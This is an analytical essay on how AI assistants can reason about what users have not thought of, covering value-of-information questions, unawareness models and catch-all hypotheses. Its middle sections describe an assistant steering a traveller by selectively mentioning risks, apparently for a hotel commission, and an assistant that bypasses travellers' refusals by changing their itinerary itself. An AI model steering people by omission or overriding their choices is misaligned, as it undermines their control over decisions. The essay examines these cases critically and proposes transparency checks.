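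$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a G(a \mid m)\Big] - C > \max_a G(a)$$

Here $G(a)$ is the expected reward from action $a$ under the assistant's beliefs about the user. $G(a \mid m)$ is the same quantity after the user's answer $m$, and $C$ is a penalty for the effort of reading and answering the question. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and several questions. It then simulates how the user would answer each question under each hypothesis, and what it would do next.

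In the traveller's case, the assistant could ask how bad an eruption would be for her. Without an answer, the best it can do is leave her plan alone, for an average of 9.52. With a truthful answer, it could choose the better place every time, for an average of 9.72. The answer raises the average by 0.20, so the assistant should ask when the burden of the question on her is less than that.

This rule differs from choosing the question that most reduces uncertainty, because a question can reveal a lot about the user without changing what the assistant should do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two on ambiguous factual questions, using a small language model. Their method reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The gap in correctness is small, but the range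 of achievable scores is also narrow, since an assistant that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62.

The saving was larger when users could correct a wrong answer. The value-of-information method then needed an average of 3.6 questions and corrections to score 0.57, while the other version needed 6.9 to score 0.58. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh questions in this way, and they generally asked for less clarification the more they reasoned. On household tasks, with no examples of other users to learn from, the value-of-information method satisfied about half of the user's preferences, virtually matching an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

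The simulated users in these tests had a fixed intent, so a question could not make them aware of anything. A real user might start to care about something they hadn't thought of until the assistant asked. If the assistant asks the flat-hunter whether she would prefer thick walls or a balcony, she learns that walls can differ and may form a new preference.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a question can never lower the expected reward, leaving aside any penalty for asking it. The proof assumes that questions "change only information", not the available actions or their values. It also assumes that the assistant chooses the final action, but the traveller makes her own final choice. If the assistant asks how bad an eruption would be and says nothing more, half of all travellers will put the risk at 5%. The average result then falls by 0.16, from 9.52 to 9.36, although the rule predicts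 a gain of 0.20.

De Peuter and Kaski come closer to modelling how mentioning something affects a person, because their assistant expects its suggestions to change what the person does. It plans several steps ahead, and values a suggestion partly for what the person's response will reveal. In their simulated inventory problem, its advice raised people's average earnings from 124 to 186, close to the 188 achieved by a program that was given their true reward function and made every decision itself. But a suggestion in this model only brings an action to mind, so the model would not predict the traveller's mistake.

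An assistant can limit the problem by starting with an open question, such as "Is there anything that would ruin the week for you?" If the traveller answers that she must never be far from a hospital, the assistant can recommend the mainland without bringing up the volcano. She can only answer with things she has already thought of, but the assistant can always ask a specific question afterwards. The order matters because the assistant can't make her unaware of a possibility again once it has asked about it.

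### Choosing what to leave out

No assistant can mention everything. Suppose that reading about a risk takes time and attention worth 0.01 to the traveller. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 0.0001, so reading about that risk is a hundred times worse for her than the risk itself. Reading about a hundred such risks would lose her 1, which is the whole difference between the island (10) and the mainland (9). Long lists also make it harder to notice the one item that matters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for this by letting users say how many words they are willing to read and write in each message, with a penalty for going over.

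However, an assistant can steer people without saying anything untrue by choosing what to mention. Suppose the mainland has its own danger, say a flood, that is as unlikely and as harmful as the eruption, and the traveller assigns a 2% probability to any danger she hears about.

| What the assistant mentions | Value of the island in her eyes | Value of the mainland in her eyes | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
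| Neither danger | 10 | 9 | Island |
| Only the eruption | 8 | 9 | Mainland |
| Only the flood | 10 | 7 | Island |
| Both dangers | 8 | 7 | Island |

An assistant that earned a commission on mainland hotels could steer her to the mainland just by mentioning the volcano. If it mentions both dangers, she exaggerates each equally and still makes the right choice. So when an assistant brings up a risk of one option, it should also mention comparable risks of the others, even though this takes more of the person's attention.

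She would find it hard to notice such steering. Auster and Pavoni describe the same difficulty in a version of their model in which the manager can propose a new product after seeing the job. The director can't compare his proposal with the ones he would have made for other jobs, because she doesn't know those products exist. She therefore learns less from his proposals than a fully aware director would, and accepts many of them. In their model this benefits both, but it also leaves her little chance of working out his motives from what he doesn't mention.

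De Peuter and Kaski consider advice safer than letting an assistant act alone, because people can reject bad advice. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person could exploit her biases to weaken her control. Their day-trip experiment included simulated travellers who refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. A version of the assistant that could change the itinerary itself bypassed this refusal and produced better trips with less effort from the travellers. Whether that counts as help depends on why a traveller refused, since she may have a blind spot or be unable to walk far.

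An assistant can also steer a person when it has no interests of its own. In the traveller's case, an assistant that couldn't give her a probability she trusted would do better on average by saying nothing. Silence would spare most travellers a scare that would leave them worse off, but one in five would go somewhere she would never choose if she knew the facts. The assistant's estimate of one in five may also be wrong, and if it says nothing, it can't learn this from her reaction. Silence is easy to defend when the possible loss is small, but much harder when the loss is severe or permanent, because that is when the person has most reason to want to decide for herself.

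People can keep some of this control by saying in advance what they want to be told. The traveller could ask to hear about anything with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of putting her in hospital. She doesn't need to have thought of volcanoes to make that request, because she already understands what a hospital stay would mean to her. The assistant could also keep a list of what it decided not to mention and let her read it at any time. Most people would probably never read it, but a regulator or a consumer group could check whether the omissions tended to favour one hotel.

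## What if the assistant has not thought of the possibility either?

An assistant's list of the risks it decided not to mention can only contain risks it thought of. Most of the models so far have the same limit. The lattice of state spaces has a richest space, which belongs to the analyst, and the formula for averaging over consideration sets needs a list of the options a person might have missed. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, object that models of unawareness in logic and game theory take "an omniscient view".

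This is a problem for assistance because an assistant can model a person as unaware only of things that it can itself describe. Suppose the plain pack of peanuts (B) carries a warning about traces of sesame. The shopper is allergic to sesame, but the assistant has no concept of allergies. It allows for the possibility that she has missed B, so it shows her B and then sees her buy A again. Under the earlier assumptions, it is now 93% confident that she likes flashy packs. Allowing for her unawareness didn't help, because it was the assistant that was unaware of allergies. In other cases the person is unaware of the possibility too, as when neither the couple nor their assistant thinks of street festivals.

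### Searching for unknown actions

One way to do without the complete view is to model an agent that knows its own list may be incomplete. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task with many steps, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and rewards. The agent knows about only some of the actions at first. It also has an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent didn't know it had.

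Let $D(j,t)$ be the probability that the $t$-th attempt at exploring reveals a new action, given that $j$ actions are still undiscovered and all earlier attempts failed. Somebody feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with every spot she rules out, so $D$ rises with $t$. Somebody looking for a proof may lose hope as time passes, so $D$ falls. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to behave almost optimally if

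$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) = \infty$$

If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this when a missing action would improve on the known ones. The table shows the difference for an agent with one action left to find.

| Chance of success on attempt $t$ | Sum over all attempts | Chance that the action is still missing after 99 attempts | After 9,999 attempts |
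|---|---|---|---|
| $1/10$ | Infinite | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| $1/(t+1)$ | Infinite | 1% | 0.01% |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | Finite | 50.5% | 50.005% |

In the last row, the agent never has more than an even chance of finding the action, however long it searches. This is true even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action is worth. Learning can be slow even when the sum is infinite. If the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of a logarithm, the agent may need exponential time.

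Halpern and colleagues also give an algorithm, URMAX, that explores in each state until a further discovery there is unlikely. It doesn't require the number of actions as an input, but it does require $D$, which they treat as the agent's own estimate. An agent that overestimates its chances of discovery will stop exploring too soon, believing it has found everything. A long run of failures can't show whether the sum is infinite, because that depends on attempts the agent hasn't made yet. An agent learning to fly a helicopter can easily meet the condition, since it can sample at random from a finite set of control inputs, but an assistant looking for things a person might care about has no such set to sample from.

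### Learning what is missing from an expert

The explore action leaves open where new ideas come from. In Innes and Lascarides's method they come from an expert, who can reveal missing factors (features of the situation, such as rain) as well as missing actions. The agent learns from the expert in three ways:

- If it has been doing badly, the expert names a better action for the step it has just taken, which may be an action it had never heard of.
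- If the expert recommends an action in one situation and advises against it in another that looks identical to the agent, the agent asks what was different.
- If no reward function based on the factors it knows fits the rewards it has received, it asks for another factor that affects the reward.

When the agent learns of a new factor, it keeps the relative probabilities of its old hypotheses about what affects what, and sets aside a share of the probability (10% in the tests) for hypotheses that include the new factor. Innes and Lascarides compare this kind of learning to reverse Bayesianism.

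They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the smaller one, which has 256 combinations of state and action, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. At the start the robot knows only one action, moving, and one factor, whether the owner has coffee. The larger task, with 774,144 combinations, is a factory that shapes, paints and joins parts. The agent started with four of the 14 actions and one of the 14 factors. In both tasks the agent converged on optimal behaviour, and did so faster than a version that discarded what it had learned whenever it discovered something new. When the expert was more tolerant of mistakes, the coffee robot typically never heard about the umbrella, because it did well enough without one that the expert stayed silent. This made little difference to its total reward.

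These are early results, and they still rely on somebody with a complete view. Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert knows the whole task, cooperates and is never wrong. A user can fill this role when she knows something her assistant doesn't. Suppose the allergic shopper buys A for herself but B when she visits her mother. An assistant that relies on the Boltzmann rule will treat her mixed choices as random, whereas one that looks for conflicts could ask her what was different about the weeks she bought B. But the couple can't tell their assistant about street festivals if they have never thought of them.

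Innes and Lascarides describe a 2016 follow-up in which Nan Rong applied the explore model to a robot-motion problem with around 1,000 states. Language models have since given assistants another source of ideas. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, for example, a language model generates the hypotheses, so nobody has to list them in advance. This greatly widens the range of possibilities an assistant can consider, but the assistant still can't consider one that the language model doesn't generate.

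### Suspecting that something is missing

An assistant that can't name what it has missed can still suspect that it has missed something. Theorists call this awareness of unawareness, and it is hard to fit into a standard model of belief. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, study games in which a player believes whatever is true in every course of the game that she considers possible. She is aware of everything in those courses, so "there is something I am unaware of" is false in all of them. Grant and Quiggin prove that she can therefore never believe this statement, even after the game has surprised her many times.

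Grant and Quiggin conclude that people have to rely on induction to judge whether they are overlooking something. Somebody who has often discovered things she had overlooked can expect to discover more, and somebody who sees others overlook things can infer that she probably does too. An assistant can reason in both ways. It can learn from the times a user told it about a factor it didn't know, and from the times it saw the shopper miss a pack.

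The same reasoning can stop the sale of the firm whose owner overlooked a possible innovation and whose buyer overlooked a possible lawsuit. Each knows that the other has missed something. If the buyer infers that she has probably missed something too, and that the owner may know what it is, she has a reason to turn down the deal.

Taken to an extreme, this suspicion would stop anyone from doing anything. Grant and Quiggin suggest that people can set it aside in "small worlds", simple problems with few steps left, if they have always anticipated the relevant possibilities in similar problems. Buying peanuts may be a small world, but choosing a career is not. However, induction supports only the claim that something is missing, not an estimate of how likely that is to matter.

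### How often to expect something new

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how somebody can give a probability to the next observation being new without being able to describe it. Suppose that she has made $n$ observations of $k$ different kinds, and that kind $j$ has come up $n_j$ times. Then

$$P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{n + \theta}, \qquad P(\text{kind } j) = \frac{n_j - \alpha}{n + \theta}$$

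The constant $\theta$ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start. The constant $\alpha$, which is at least 0 and below 1, reflects how strongly past novelty leads her to expect more. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, the probability of something new is $1/(n+1)$, a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

An assistant could apply this to the reasons people give for refusing its suggestions. Suppose the couple have turned down 19 hotels, ten for price, six for noise and three for distance.

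| Reason for the next refusal | De Morgan's rule | With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 47.5% |
| Noise | 30% | 27.5% |
| Distance | 15% | 12.5% |
| Something new | 5% | 12.5% |

If they refuse the next hotel because of mould, which they had never mentioned, the relative likelihood of price and noise stays the same under either rule, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But the probability of another new reason falls slightly under De Morgan's rule, to 4.8%, and rises under the other rule, to 14.3%. Either change can make sense. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, point out that each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA revealed how much biologists still didn't know. Participants in the urn experiments also came to expect more novelty after a surprise.

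Schipper derives the formula from assumptions about how a person bets. The central one is that only the pattern of repetitions matters, not the order. This is reasonable while the couple keep looking for the same kind of hotel, but less so once they have a baby. The formula also predicts only that a new reason will turn up, not what it will be or how strongly the couple will feel about it.

### Should there always be a catch-all?

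An assistant could add a catch-all to its hypotheses, a placeholder for "something I have not thought of". De Canson argues that a rational person would always keep one and give it some probability. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that such a catch-all makes sense, because "all the other ways the world might be" is well defined only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which a person with limited awareness has no access to. They accept a more modest placeholder for whatever a person thinks she may have left out. But they don't want a general theory to require one, because some people never suspect that they have left anything out.

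Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, takes a middle position. People may include a catch-all, but the arguments that they must always include one fail. If they do include one, they shouldn't give it a definite prior probability, or give a definite probability to what they would observe if it were true.

The peanut example shows why that second probability is a problem. Suppose the assistant starts with 45% for flashy packs, 45% for thrift and 10% for some other motive, and the shopper buys A. To apply Bayes' rule, it has to assign a probability to her buying A for a motive it has never thought of. A probability of 1 raises the catch-all to 18%, while 0.1 lowers it to 2%, and the assistant has no good reason to prefer either figure. In both cases, though, the odds of flashy packs against thrift are 0.88 to 0.12. The assistant can therefore compare the tastes it can name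 without choosing a figure, but it can't calculate the exact probability of either.

For an assistant, the modest catch-all seems better than none. It only has to cover motives that might bear on this purchase, so Steele and Stefánsson's objection to the grander version doesn't apply. Without it, the assistant's probabilities for flashy packs and thrift must add up to 100%, so the assistant has to attribute choices caused by the shopper's allergy to one or the other. Giving the catch-all a range such as 2% to 18% is awkward to work with, but it represents the assistant's uncertainty better than zero does.

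### What is the catch-all worth to a person?

To choose for someone, an assistant also needs a value for outcomes it can't describe. Karni and Vierø show how a person's choices can reveal that value. In their example, a patient chooses between an old medicine and a new one. Each can succeed, fail or lead to "none of the above", such as a side effect nobody has imagined.

Suppose success is worth 100 to her and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails, and years of use have convinced her that it holds no surprises. She thinks the new one has a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of something unforeseen. If $u$ is the value she gives to the unforeseen outcome, the new medicine is worth

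$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.1 \times u = 70 + 0.1u$$

If she takes the old medicine, which is worth 60, $u$ must be below −100. She may also bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed. An observer whose model has no catch-all would find these two choices contradictory, but Karni and Vierø take them as a sign that she is aware of her own unawareness. The observer can separate $u$ from the 10% by offering her bets, with ordinary prizes, on whether anything unforeseen will turn up.

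The value found in this way reflects her fear of the unknown, or her excitement about it. An assistant has good reason to respect that value when she chooses a medicine, but it doesn't predict how much she would mind the actual side effect. If someone has never suspected that there are possibilities she hasn't thought of, she has no such attitude for the assistant to infer.

The assistant can't avoid the problem by giving the catch-all a reward of zero, because a reward function has no natural zero. If we subtract 100 from all the known rewards, the patient's choices between known outcomes stay the same, but a catch-all reward of zero goes from being as bad as failure to being as good as success. Innes and Lascarides's agent starts by assuming that a newly discovered factor makes no difference to the value of a state. This is a sensible default for an agent that will soon see the rewards,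 but an assistant usually has to infer them from what the person does.

Extreme values are no better. Karni and Vierø describe a later model by Grant and Quiggin in which any option that could lead to an unfavourable surprise ranks below every option without surprises. An assistant that used this ranking would rule out the new medicine even if it assigned a bad surprise an extremely low probability.

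Often, however, the assistant doesn't need to know $u$. If both medicines had a 10% chance of leading to something unforeseen, and the patient felt the same about it in either case, $0.1u$ would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. The value of $u$ matters only when one option is more likely than the other to lead to something unforeseen.

The assistant may also know what an outcome would be like without knowing what could cause it. It can't list everything that might keep the couple awake, but it can find out how much they would mind losing a night's sleep. It can then set aside some probability for causes it hasn't thought of. This wouldn't work for an outcome that is itself new to everyone.

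### Gaps that neither side foresaw

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, compares the reward functions that developers write for AI systems with contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what each party gets for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because nobody thinks of everything, drafting takes effort and courts can't check some of the terms. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so they may be right for the circumstances the designer thought about but wrong for others.

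A standard example is a robot that earns reward only for moving boxes and ignores a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would normally walk around the vase, because movers know they aren't supposed to break things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts between people work as well as they do because law and culture supply the missing terms. They propose a research agenda for building AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way, but they don't test a method.

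Suppose the couple are in their room on the square when a brass band starts up outside at midnight. Neither they nor their assistant had thought of festivals, so nothing in their record shows what they would want. But the assistant may know that hotel guests can reasonably ask for a quieter room, and that it shouldn't spend a client's money on a second hotel without asking. These norms cover noise and money in general, so the assistant can apply them to a festival nobody foresaw, provided it recognises the problem when it arises.

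That can be too late if the harm is severe, and there may be no settled norm for a possibility that is new to everyone. Parties to a contract sometimes plan for this by agreeing to renegotiate once they know more, or by leaving the gap for a court to fill. An assistant can likewise go back and ask the people it is helping.

Norms also reflect what people generally expect, and this couple may love brass bands. If the assistant requests a room at the back because most guests would want one, it shouldn't record that choice of room as evidence of what the couple likes.
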